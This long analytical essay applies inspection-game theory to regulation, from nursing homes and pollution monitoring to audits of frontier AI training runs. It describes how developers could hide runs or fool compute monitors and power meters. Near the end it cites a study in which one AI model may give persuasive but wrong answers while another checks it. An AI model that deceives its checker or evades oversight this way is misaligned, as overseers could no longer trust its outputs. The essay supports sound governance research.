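| The auditor wants both, and neither aim dominates (Varas and colleagues) | Inspection-free interval, then a chance of inspection, then a constant hazard rate | Time-dependent |
| Perfect inspections, and compliance mainly speeds up success (Ball and Knoepfle) | Fixed dates | Time-dependent |
| Perfect inspections, and compliance mainly prevents failure (Ball and Knoepfle) | Constant hazard rate | Stationary |
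| Perfect inspections, with neither successes nor failures (Ball and Knoepfle) | Fixed dates or a constant hazard rate, at equal cost | Either |
| Imperfect inspections, and compliance strongly prevents failure (Ball and Knoepfle) | Inspection-free interval, then a chance of inspection, then a constant hazard rate | Time-dependent |
| Imperfect inspections in other cases (Ball and Knoepfle) | Fixed dates | Time-dependent |
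| One review and a tight limit on rewards (Cetemen and colleagues) | A review partway through, possibly on a random date | Time-dependent |
| The auditor also chooses how precise its checks are (Wong) | Checks that become rarer and more precise | Time-dependent |

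## What do firms do when they can predict inspections?

The models of inspection timing assume that a firm takes less care when it knows that no inspection is near. US nursing homes behave this way. State inspectors must visit each home without notice at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. A home doesn't know the date, but it knows that another visit is unlikely soon after the last one and almost due after 14 months. Gandhi and colleagues studied what homes do between visits, which researchers can rarely observe because most regulators see compliance only when they inspect.

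### Nursing homes between inspections

Gandhi and colleagues built an index of each nursing home's effort from federal payroll records, which list who worked there each day from 2017 to 2019, and patient assessments, which record how often the home used physical restraints or antipsychotic drugs. They took patients' dates of death from Medicare records for 2013 to 2019.

The hazard rate stays near zero until about 35 weeks after an inspection and then climbs steeply. Effort and patient survival both follow a U shape between inspections. Effort is elevated but falling for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may still return to check that the home has corrected its faults. It then stays flat until the hazard rate begins to rise, and climbs until the next inspection.

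The effect on each patient is small. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4% lower mortality, but outside the inspection week, effort varies by less than a fifth of a standard deviation over the cycle. This implies that mortality changes by about 1% at most. Patients' health on admission did not change over the cycle, so changes in the mix of patients probably don't explain the pattern.

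Homes could also be responding to tip-offs about the exact date. Gandhi and colleagues argue against this because staffing jumps when inspectors arrive but does not rise in the three weeks before. Homes that inspectors visit earlier than usual also do slightly worse. Chen and Dillender (2025) are more cautious in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*. They warn that recorded start dates are unreliable, and found that some changes, such as temporarily sending patients to hospital, peak earlier than staffing does. Some homes may therefore have had a little warning, and random dates would help less if warnings continued.

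Random dates also wouldn't change how homes behave during the visit itself, which lasts about five days. Chen and Dillender found that homes add staff and admit up to 9% fewer patients while inspectors are present, and that nearly all these changes disappear once the inspectors leave. An inspection therefore probably makes a home look better than it usually is. Inspections still help to rank homes, since being treated in a highly rated home lowers a patient's chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points.

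### Simulating other inspection policies

The evidence so far comes from observed behavior under one inspection regime. To compare that regime with others, Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which a home chooses its effort each week, weighing the cost of effort against a better result if inspectors come. They estimated the costs from the observed rise in effort and simulated what homes would do under different hazard rates.

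The table shows lives saved per year compared with no inspections. Information is 100% if the regulator knows every home's current quality exactly, and 0% if it knows nothing.

| Simulated policy | Lives saved per year | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant hazard rate, same frequency | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed dates, same frequency | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |
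| Constant hazard rate, 25% more inspections | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Inspecting at a constant hazard rate, with the same average frequency, saves 10% more lives than the current timing. Doing 10% more inspections would achieve the same gain. The regulator loses 2.7% of its information under the constant rate. Inspecting on fixed dates saves 12.9% fewer lives than the current timing and adds almost no information.

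A constant hazard rate does better because effort responds less and less to additional risk. Raising the weekly chance of an inspection from zero to 2% increases effort more than raising it from 8% to 10%, so the regulator gains by moving risk from the end of the cycle to the middle, when inspections had been unlikely. In the model, an inspection result also depends almost entirely on recent effort, with the current week counting for 75% and the last four weeks together for more than 99%. A home that knows the date can therefore neglect its patients for most of the year and recover in time. Varas and colleagues' theory also favors random dates when evidence fades this quickly.

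The 2.7% figure understates the loss of information. Permanent differences between homes account for 46.7% of the variation in quality, and the model assumes the regulator knows these under any policy. Timing can therefore affect only the 9.6 points the regulator knows beyond that, and random dates lose 1.5 of those, or about 16%. Judging from the table, a regulator that switched to random dates would need roughly a fifth more inspections to be as well informed as it is now. Whether that matters depends on what it does with the information. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that it would have to value one percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current timing.

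Their results also imply that extra inspections save about 9% more lives when timing is unpredictable, because 25% more inspections save another 247 lives with a constant hazard rate and 226 with the current timing. They write that extra inspections are 50% more effective at saving lives when timing is unpredictable, which is a much larger difference than their results imply.

No home in the data faced a constant hazard rate, so the closest real comparison is between states with more and less regular inspections. In states with less regular inspections, effort falls more slowly after an inspection and rises just as fast before the next one, as one would expect from the model. But these states may differ in other ways. Gandhi and colleagues' confidence interval for the gain, 88 to 96 lives, covers only uncertainty about the model's parameters, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

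A constant hazard rate would also violate the existing rule that inspections be no more than 15 months apart. With inspections 53 weeks apart on average, more than a quarter of the gaps would exceed that limit. Any such limit makes the hazard rate rise as the deadline approaches, even if the regulator doesn't intend to be predictable.

### A published calendar

Firms can predict some US air-quality monitoring because the dates are public. Many sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each year's calendar in advance. The hazard rate is therefore one on the sixth day and zero on the other five. A random schedule would cost more to administer.

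Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on every day of the cycle. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, but the gap varied a lot because most counties are in no danger of breaking the limit. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and there was no gap when pollution had been far below the standard.

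Two comparisons make it likely that the calendar caused the gap. Sites that measured pollution every day had no gap, and the gap disappeared where regulators closed a site that measured every sixth day. After a closure, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on monitored days without emitting more later to make up for it, so the calendar did reduce pollution, but only on one day in six.

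Local governments seem to have helped. They decide when to issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Penalties for dirty air fall on the whole county, so its government has a reason to coordinate the response.

A predictable schedule doesn't always produce a large gap. At sites that measured pollution every third day, also on a public calendar, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Zou did detect a response at the three-day sites far from any daily monitor. Doubling the frequency may therefore remove much of the problem without making the dates random, although it costs more.

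### An experiment with predictable and unpredictable visits

A field experiment in Chile tested unpredictable inspections, which the nursing-home study only simulates. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish breed. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the government to send inspectors to street markets, and randomly varied how predictable and how frequent the visits were. They also sent people posing as customers to try to buy hake.

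Inspections reduced illegal sales overall, but visits on a predictable schedule became less effective as vendors learned the pattern and moved their sales to other days and markets. This is stronger evidence for unpredictable timing than the nursing-home simulation, because it comes from comparing vendors who actually faced different policies.

More frequent visits were also less effective, which none of the models discussed so far would predict. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this by adding a third option besides complying and violating, which is to hide the fish, for example in a cooler at the back of the stall. In their explanation, hiding takes little effort, and vendors learn more about where inspectors look with each visit.

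The chance of inspection needed to deter vendors then rises as they gain experience. Suppose selling hake is worth 1 and the fine is 4. A vendor who sells openly is deterred once the chance of inspection exceeds 25%. If hiding the fish costs 0.2 and avoids the fine half the time, the expected fine is only 2 times the chance of inspection, and the threshold rises to 0.8/2, or 40%. A 30% chance of inspection would deter new vendors but not experienced ones who hide their fish. An auditor that inspects at a constant rate may therefore need to vary what it checks, or its inspections will gradually become less effective.

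The evidence from nursing homes, air monitoring and fish markets gives good reason to avoid long, predictable periods without inspections when each inspection mainly reveals recent conduct. It is much weaker evidence that the hazard rate should be exactly constant. Gandhi and colleagues compared a constant hazard rate with one that is near zero for 35 weeks and one that is zero for a year. None of these studies tested the small departures from a constant rate that theory sometimes recommends, such as the two-week break after each inspection in Varas and colleagues' example.

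### A benchmark for audits of AI and online platforms

Little comparable evidence exists for AI companies. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) instead simulates a company that reports a number to an auditor over 12 rounds. The true number lies between 0 and 1 and drifts at random. When the auditor audits a round, it learns the true number and compares it with the report. Burnat and Davidson designed the simulation with the European Union's rules for AI systems and large online platforms in mind, under which companies report regularly on matters such as content moderation.

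The company follows one of five strategies:

- It reports the value from two rounds earlier.
- It adds 0.05 to the true value in every round.
- It makes five noisy estimates and reports the highest.
- It bases its report on 100 cases rather than 1,000 and adds 0.05, whenever the true value is below 0.4.
- It reports honestly in rounds that it expects the auditor to audit, and adds 0.05 in the others.

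The auditor allows for sampling error. It flags a report based on n cases only if the reported value r differs from the true one by more than

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.5, this margin is 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100. A company can therefore hide an exaggeration of 0.05 in two ways. It can exaggerate only in rounds that the auditor skips, which Burnat and Davidson call *coverage failure*. Or it can report on so few cases that the exaggeration fits within the margin, which they call *granularity failure*. Auditing every round prevents coverage failure but not granularity failure.

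One of the five audit policies flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. It catches the fourth strategy at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that has only 100 cases to report.

The table compares how all five policies perform against a company that always exaggerates and one that exaggerates only between expected audits. The company knows the audit dates in advance, except for audits added by escalation. *Exposure* is the size of the exaggeration times the number of cases, added up over the unaudited rounds.

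| Audit policy | Exposure if the company always exaggerates | Exposure if it exaggerates only between expected audits |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | 550 | 550 |
| Every third round | 400 | 400 |
| Four random rounds, with the dates published | 400 | 400 |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample | 400 | 400 |
| Two audits, then every round after a suspicious finding | 200 | 500 |

Every policy catches the first company, and none catches the second. The last policy, *escalation*, is history-dependent. The auditor plans to audit the fifth and ninth rounds, but if it finds a gap of more than 0.04, it audits every round from then on. If a company always exaggerates, the auditor finds a gap in the fifth round and audits the remaining seven, so only the first four rounds go unaudited. If the company is honest in the fifth and ninth rounds, the auditor never escalates, and exposure is higher than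 with four ordinary audits. An escalation rule therefore needs initial audits that the company cannot predict.

The company goes on exaggerating after the auditor has caught it, and exposure falls to 200 only because the measure leaves out audited rounds. Burnat and Davidson don't specify payoffs or solve for an equilibrium, so no company in their benchmark is ever deterred. Their results are about which misreports an auditor would notice, and can't establish which policy is best against a company that chooses its best response to that policy.

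### Keeping the realised schedule secret

Four random audits do no better than four regular ones in the table because the auditor publishes the dates it has drawn. Burnat and Davidson also tested a version in which the auditor publishes the odds but keeps the dates secret. A company that exaggerates in every round is then caught in all 30 simulations, after 1.3 rounds on average. One that guesses four audit dates and is honest only on those is also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds on average. This is unsurprising, because the company escapes only if it guesses all four dates correctly, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12.

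Secrecy matters even more when the developer responds to incentives. With a penalty c of 3, inspecting each run with probability one quarter is just enough to deter a developer that knows only the odds. If the developer knew in advance which runs would be inspected, it would violate on all the others and gain 0.75 per run on average, at no risk. The auditor must therefore keep each inspection decision secret until the developer can no longer change what it did on that run.

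Keeping the dates secret doesn't remove the usual weakness of a fixed number of inspections, which is that a company can tell when they have run out. A company that sees the audits as they happen can exaggerate safely after the fourth and last one, when 1.6 rounds remain on average.

### Policies that react to past findings

None of the field studies tests whether an auditor gains by basing the chance of an inspection on its past findings. The experiment in Chile varied the timing and frequency of visits, and the air-monitoring calendar doesn't depend on what the monitors record. Cason and Gangadharan's experiment did test a history-dependent policy, but with students in a laboratory.

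Nursing homes offer a hint, because inspectors return to check on faults they found. Homes make more effort while a return visit is possible and cut back as soon as the last one is over. Homes with a fault in their last inspection also increase their effort more as the next inspection approaches. But homes with faults may differ from others in many ways, and Gandhi and colleagues' simulations hold behavior during the return-visit period fixed.

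*Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, comes closer. It estimates large gains from US regulators' harsher treatment of repeat violators of air-pollution rules. These estimates also come from a model of an existing regime, and they do not isolate the effect of more frequent inspections because repeat violators face higher fines too.

A recent change to nursing-home inspections might provide better evidence. Regulators announced that from September 2026 about 12% of homes, those rated "lower risk", would receive a shorter inspection covering fewer residents, according to the Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the change. If homes can earn that rating through good results and lose it through bad ones, the lower-risk group would resemble the lenient group in Harrington's scheme. Daily payroll records could then show whether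 the prospect of a lighter inspection makes homes keep up their effort between visits.

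## Do frontier training runs fit these models?

The chips in a data centre look the same whether or not the developer is following the rules, so an auditor can't check compliance by looking, unlike a nursing-home inspector, who can count the staff on duty. How much an inspection deters therefore depends on what records a training run leaves behind and whether the developer can alter them.

### What an auditor can check

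An auditor may want to know how much computation and what data a run used, and whether the logs and saved copies of the model (*checkpoints*) are genuine. It may also ask whether the developer ran the required safety tests on the right model, and how its own staff use the model before release.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early and detailed design for checking computation, data and checkpoints. A model in training is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, spread over many chips. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally copies the chip's share of the weights into storage and records a *hash* of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy. The developer must also keep a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. The auditor later picks chips at random, reads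 their hashes, and checks that the transcript would have produced those weights. The auditor has to know which chips the developer owns, so Shavit would also track chips from the factory onward.

The chips must save copies of the weights at random moments, because a developer that knew when a copy was due could swap in fake weights just before it. Shavit uses a constant hazard rate, with each chip saving one copy every ten days on average. A chip that works on a run for 30 days then has a 95% chance of saving at least one copy. The hashes of these copies stay on record, so the auditor can read them on a fixed date each month as long as it picks the chips at random.

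Suppose the rules forbid runs above 10²⁵ operations and a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By Shavit's calculation, inspectors who check about 770 chips a year have a 90% chance of catching any run that reaches twice the limit no more than a month after it ends. If the limit were 13 times higher, about 60 chips a year would be enough, because a bigger run leaves traces on more chips.

In a later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the problem into two tasks: checking that declared uses of chips were what the developer claims and followed the rules, and checking that there were no undeclared uses. They describe six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The last three could start with little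 preparation. They warn that the technical ones will probably remain possible to evade until there is substantial further research.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes *compute accounting*, in which the developer lists everything its chips did, the auditor re-runs a sample of the listed jobs, and both then check that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Exact re-running is difficult because large training systems do not reproduce their results to the last digit. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a check that compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and tolerates small numerical differences. Cryptographic proofs of training would give stronger guarantees but still require too much computation for routine use on large runs.

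Other tools protect the records themselves. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that signs a record of the model, data and settings, so that anyone can detect later changes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic into and out of a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic.

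Safety tests and internal use are harder to check this way. For tests, the auditor needs to know that the tested model is the one the developer trained or uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip that can confirm which weights it loaded, but add that the science of testing models is at an early stage. For internal use, the auditor relies mostly on access logs, decision records and interviews.

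### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits by how much the conclusions depend on trusting the company. The table summarises their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical audit | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of tests through an outside connection, plus some internal information | Undisclosed runs, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
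| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal documents, compute records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed runs, problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, with compute accounting and continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
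| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by independent teams, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

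The developer in an inspection game would deceive the auditor whenever it would benefit from doing so. Only the two highest audit levels are designed for such a developer. An AAL-2 audit could discover that a developer skipped tests on a run the auditor sampled, but it could not discover an undisclosed run. An auditor at that level therefore cannot deter undisclosed runs, whatever inspection dates it chooses.

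The costs also raise doubts about an assumption all the models share, that inspections are scarce. A few million dollars a year is little for a frontier developer, and there are only a few such developers. A shortage of expert staff, untested technology and developers' reluctance to share secrets probably limit inspections more than money does. An auditor that overcame those limits could inspect every large run.

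### The case for security games

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for applying this kind of game theory to AI oversight in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. They propose *Stackelberg security games*, the models behind the airport and air-marshal schedules. In these games, a defender with limited resources commits to a randomized plan for protecting several targets, and an attacker studies the plan and picks one target.

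They suggest three uses. In the first, an attacker corrupts some of the human ratings used to train models, and the defender decides which ratings to check. Earlier experiments showed that corrupting 1–5% of these ratings can noticeably change a model's behavior. In the second, an organization divides its reviewers among subjects such as medicine, law and programming, where models fail at different rates and with different consequences. In the third, a company assigns tasks to models that differ in reliability.

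No developer in these games decides whether to break a rule during a training run. The company that trains or deploys the model is often the defender, and the attacker may be a dishonest rater, a malicious user or chance. Chance failures do not adapt to the defender's policy and cannot be deterred, so a defender facing them should look where they are most likely or most harmful. The conference published the proposal in a track for speculative ideas, and Kim and colleagues prove nothing about when to inspect. Their argument for assuming a well-informed attacker still applies to training runs, because people can often learn part of an audit policy by watching who gets checked, and a policy that works against an attacker who knows all of it will probably also work against one who knows less.

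No theorem deals with frontier training runs directly, so the best available test is to compare these runs with the earlier models' assumptions.

### Few developers and long runs

An auditor that shares its inspections among 100 three-stage runs can almost always inspect each stage with a constant probability of one half if it has capacity for 13% more inspections than it needs on average. With four such runs, the auditor needs six inspections on average but must be able to carry out ten, or 67% more. An auditor with few developers and no spare capacity would have to vary the probability with the number of inspections left, as in von Stengel's game.

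Frontier runs last for weeks or months. If a run has a known end and its own small allowance of inspections, the probability of inspection should rise toward the end. But the end is less clear than the model assumes, because the developer decides when to stop and so knows the date before the auditor does. An auditor that saved its last inspection for the final stage might miss that stage unless the developer had to give notice before finishing. Run lengths are also changing, and Epoch AI, a research group, has combined trends in training time, hardware and software to estimate when runs will stop getting longer. A policy that counts stages would adapt to such changes more easily than one that counts days.

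The run that produces a released model is also a small part of a developer's work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. If the rules cover all this work, one project follows another and there is no last period after which the developer has nothing to lose. This is closer to the model with an endless series of runs, where a constant inspection probability is best if the auditor has the resources to sustain it. The finite game fits better if the rules cover only the few largest runs and each has its own fixed allowance.

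### Records that last and records that vanish

Fixed dates can work well if evidence of past violations lasts, whereas random dates are better if the developer can erase it.

Training runs produce both evidence that lasts and evidence that can disappear. A hash stored on a chip or with an outside party will still be there next year, but chat messages in which an engineer proposes skipping a test may not be, and staff forget what they saw. Even lasting evidence can be wrong. An engineer can sign a false entry, and the signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since it was signed.

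Shavit's design suggests how to combine the two kinds of timing. The recording mechanism should act at random moments, because the developer could stage what it records at a single known time. The auditor can then read the record on fixed dates. For evidence that no machine records, such as how staff handle an unreleased model, the auditor's visits should be unpredictable. Brundage and colleagues include short-notice visits and interviews only at AAL-4, but these need far less new technology than the rest of that level, so an auditor could introduce them earlier.

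### Inspections that miss violations

The basic game assumes that an inspection always finds a violation. Suppose instead that it does so with probability d. A violation is then worth 1 − pd(1 + c) to the developer, and the deterrence threshold becomes

p ≥ 1/(d(1 + c))

With c = 3, the auditor must inspect 25% of runs if d is 1, and 50% if d is 0.5. If d is below 0.25, even inspecting every run doesn't deter the developer, so no inspection schedule will.

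*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards each year and notices a fault in a checked safeguard 80% of the time. A given fault then has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three. The work concludes that the detection rate matters more than the audit cycle, but its formula supports this only slightly. If one audit has a 16% chance of finding the fault, doubling the detection rate raises the chance to 32%, while doubling the number of audits raises it to 29%.

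A better reason to agree with the conclusion is that the formula treats each audit as a fresh chance to notice the fault, but audits that use the same method every year have the same blind spots. If the method can never reveal one fault in five, three audits find a given fault 63% of the time, and no number of audits will find more than 80% of faults. Safety tests probably have this problem, since a test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability in March will usually fail again in June. An auditor would then gain more by changing its tests than by changing when it runs them.

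False alarms make permanent punishments risky, so an auditor with unreliable tests should prefer a constant inspection probability, or a history-dependent policy whose punishments are mild and temporary.

### When one violation is too many

Solan and Zhao's best scheme deters most violations by promising one developer an unpunished violation about every two years. That might be a good trade-off for late paperwork, but it would be a terrible one if the violation meant skipping tests on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Shavit points out that once a forbidden run has produced a model, people can copy its weights without being detected, so catching the developer a month later may not undo the harm.

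If a single violation is intolerable, the auditor must reject every scheme that rewards a developer by letting it commit violations. It must keep the inspection probability at or above the threshold on every run. If the fine is all the developer can lose, a stationary policy does this with the fewest inspections. An auditor with too few inspections for this needs more inspections, heavier penalties, or the power to limit how many large runs take place at once.

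A history-dependent policy can still be useful if the rewards are harmless. Inspections are themselves a burden, since they take up staff time and may pause a run. Suppose each one costs the developer 0.2, whatever it finds, again measured in units of the gain from an uninspected violation. The auditor inspects each run with probability 0.4, but if it ever catches the developer, it inspects every later run. Being caught then costs the developer an extra 0.12 per run in inspections, which makes good standing worth V = 1.2 when δ is 0.9. With c = 0.7, the formula for good standing gives

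p ≥ 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.9 × 1.2) = 0.36

An inspection probability of 0.4 is therefore enough, compared with 0.588 if the auditor ignored the past. Two developers would need 0.8 inspections a quarter in total, which one inspector can supply, and neither would ever be allowed a violation. If the auditor caught a violation, it would need a second inspector, because the punishment would occupy the first one full-time.

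Deterrence may also be the wrong tool for the most dangerous steps. The auditor could instead forbid the developer to use a model internally or release it until an inspection has confirmed that the developer did the tests. The auditor would then inspect with probability one at that stage, so the policy is stationary if the state includes the stage of the run. This would not help against harm during training itself, which would require earlier inspections.

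### When breaking the rule speeds up the run

In Ball and Knoepfle's model, fixed inspection dates are best if compliance mainly brings success sooner, and random dates are best if it mainly prevents failure. The model assumes that a developer makes no progress while shirking, but an AI developer that skips safety tests may finish sooner. What follows is inferred from their argument and isn't covered by their theorem.

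A developer that breaks the rule to finish quickly has less to fear from a distant inspection, because the run may be over by then. It therefore discounts later inspections more heavily than the auditor, who expects compliance and a longer run. In the cases Ball and Knoepfle study, a difference in that direction makes random inspection dates cheaper.

An example with perfect inspections shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the developer earns 4 when it finishes a run and nothing before then. It finishes at a rate of 0.25 per quarter if it does the tests and 0.5 if it skips them, and the discount rate is 0.1 per quarter. If an inspection finds skipped tests, the run stops and the developer earns nothing. Complying is worth 0.25 × 4/0.35, or 2.86, and violating without any inspections is worth 0.5 × 4/0.6, or 3.33.

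| Policy | Inspections needed to deter | Expected discounted inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates during the run | One every 3.2 quarters | 0.47 |
| Constant hazard rate during the run | 0.1 per quarter | 0.29 |
| Random check when the run finishes | One finished run in seven | 0.10 |

Random dates cost about 40% less than fixed ones, but the cheapest of the three policies is a possible check when the run finishes. Ball and Knoepfle assume that inspections end with the project, whereas the records of a training run can outlast it. If the auditor can still take away the developer's whole gain after the run, the developer can't escape by finishing early, and a one-in-seven chance of a check at the finish is enough.

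The advantage of random dates during a run therefore depends on finished runs being out of the auditor's reach. They would be if the developer could erase its records, had already copied the model elsewhere, or had gained a lead over its competitors that no penalty could undo. The better choice of dates also depends on the rule. Some required tests may reveal faults that would otherwise ruin a run, so a developer that did them would succeed sooner. Ball and Knoepfle's original argument for fixed dates would apply to such a rule.

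### Payoffs that change quickly

The gain from a violation can change within weeks, and the deterrence threshold changes with it. The threshold is 25% if skipping the tests saves $10 million and the penalty is $30 million. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the delay from testing might cost the developer $30 million, which would raise the threshold to 50%. A policy that fixed the inspection probability at 25% for the whole year would then fail to deter the developer when it had the most to gain from a violation.

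The auditor could inspect at the higher rate all year, at twice the cost. It could also announce a rule that ties the inspection probability to facts both sides can observe, such as the size of a run or how soon the developer plans a release. Such a policy is stationary in those facts, although it would look time-dependent to an outsider. Or the auditor could set the penalty at three times the gain, which would keep c at 3 and the threshold at 25%. It would then have to estimate the gain after a violation, which may be no easier than estimating it beforehand.

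An audit's conclusions also go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues warn that they can become misleading "within days or weeks" as models and software change. They recommend regular deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The extra reviews are a good reason to depart from a constant probability, but they are triggered by a change in the state rather than the passage of time. Kim and colleagues raise a harder problem in deployment, where new kinds of failure can make payoffs "shift rapidly". An auditor that does not know the payoffs can't calculate a threshold and has to add a large margin.

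### Runs the auditor does not know about

All the policies so far apply only to runs that the auditor knows about, but a developer could also break the rule in a run that it never declares. Suppose that hiding a run reduces the developer's payoff by 0.3, because it must use fewer or slower chips, and that the auditor discovers a hidden run with probability h. A hidden violation is then worth 0.7 − h(1 + c) to the developer. With c = 3, this is positive if h is below 0.175, in which case inspecting every declared run would only move the violations to hidden runs.

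The auditor should then spend less effort on choosing dates and more on finding chips. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more promising than searching for secret data centres, but warn that developers may become able to split a large run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so the auditor may have to watch fairly small sites too. At known sites, the auditor can choose chips at random, much as in Shavit's design. It can't schedule inspections of unknown sites, so it has to rely on whistleblowers, purchase records and intelligence, then react to what it learns. That favours a history-dependent policy that keeps some inspections in reserve for tips.

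### Continuous monitoring

If an auditor watches every run all the time, p is 1 and there is no need to choose when to inspect. Deterrence then requires d ≥ 1/(1 + c), so it depends on how reliably the monitoring detects a violation. With c = 3, the monitoring must catch at least one violation in four. If even one violation is intolerable, the auditor will want to catch nearly all of them, and early enough to stop the harm.

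Power meters show how much detection quality can vary. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a perfect meter could fail to rule out. Some kinds of computation use much less energy than others, so the same reading is consistent with very different amounts of work. In the worst case for the auditor, hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's capacity. This exceeds 1 because they measure capacity in the number format of the declared work, and hidden work could use a faster format. With the strictest extra conditions, including the right to re-run declared work, the maximum hidden work fell to 0.059 times capacity.

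That is a twentyfold improvement, but if the same 5.9% applied to 100,000 H100 chips, it would still leave room for about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, more than four runs at the limit in Shavit's example. More frequent readings would not help, because Kimpson and colleagues already assume a perfect meter that runs continuously.

A different use of the same kind of signal did much better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a sensor recorded the current flowing into one chip. A program learned what the current looked like during permitted work and raised an alarm whenever it looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

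The test used a single chip and a model far smaller than frontier ones, and the methods used to hide training did not adapt to the monitor. The monitor could also miss hidden training without raising an alarm if the recordings of permitted work were corrupted. Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor supervise those recordings and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training. Without these checks, a long period with no alarms is weak evidence of compliance.

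False alarms become a serious problem at scale. If the rate in Kimpson's test held for each of 10,000 chips, the auditor would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour. It could make the monitor less sensitive, but that can delay detection. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, correcting for the number of audits kept false accusations rare but delayed the detection of one kind of misreporting from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

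The auditor could instead investigate a random sample of alarms. This is an inspection game again, but a much easier one for the auditor. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips would set off at least 1,000 alarms, so investigating each with a probability of only 1% would almost certainly catch the run, provided that an investigation reveals what the chip was doing. The probability can stay constant, and the developer can know it. The calculation fails if one flaw stops all the monitors from detecting the run, because the auditor would then have no alarms to sample.

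## Can an auditor bind itself to its policy?

An auditor whose policy deters every violation pays for inspections that find nothing. If the developer is going to comply anyway, the auditor would save money by skipping the next inspection. The developer can anticipate this, so it may not believe the announced policy. Most of the results so far assume that something stops the auditor from skipping inspections.

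### The game without commitment

Suppose the auditor loses 1 from an undetected violation and k from an inspection, and an inspection that finds a violation stops it before it does any harm. Both sides choose at the same time, and the developer violates with probability x. The auditor then loses k if it inspects and an average of x if it doesn't. Kolokoltsov and colleagues showed that both sides randomise in such a game. The auditor randomises only if its two losses are equal, so x must equal k. The developer must also be indifferent between violating and complying, so the auditor inspects with probability 1/(1 + c), the deterrence threshold.

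The penalty c affects only the inspection probability, and the inspection cost k affects only the violation rate. A larger penalty therefore leads to fewer inspections but does not change the violation rate. The table shows this for k = 0.1.

| | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection probability | 25% | 10% |
| Violations per run, without commitment | 10% | 10% |
| Undetected violations per run, without commitment | 7.5% | 9% |
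| Auditor's expected loss per run, without commitment | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Auditor's expected loss per run, with commitment | 0.025 | 0.01 |

Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for commitment. Without commitment, a higher penalty saves the auditor money on inspections, but the auditor loses the same amount from violations it no longer catches. With commitment, it inspects just as often as it would without commitment, but the developer complies, so the auditor keeps the whole saving.

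Without commitment, an auditor with Solan and Zhao's payoffs does even worse. It loses 1 for every violation, caught or not, so inspecting cannot reduce its loss once a violation has happened. It therefore never inspects, and the developer always violates.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a game between two AI models. One model answers questions and can gain by giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and the other decides whether to check. In equilibrium, the share of honest answers is

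(reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

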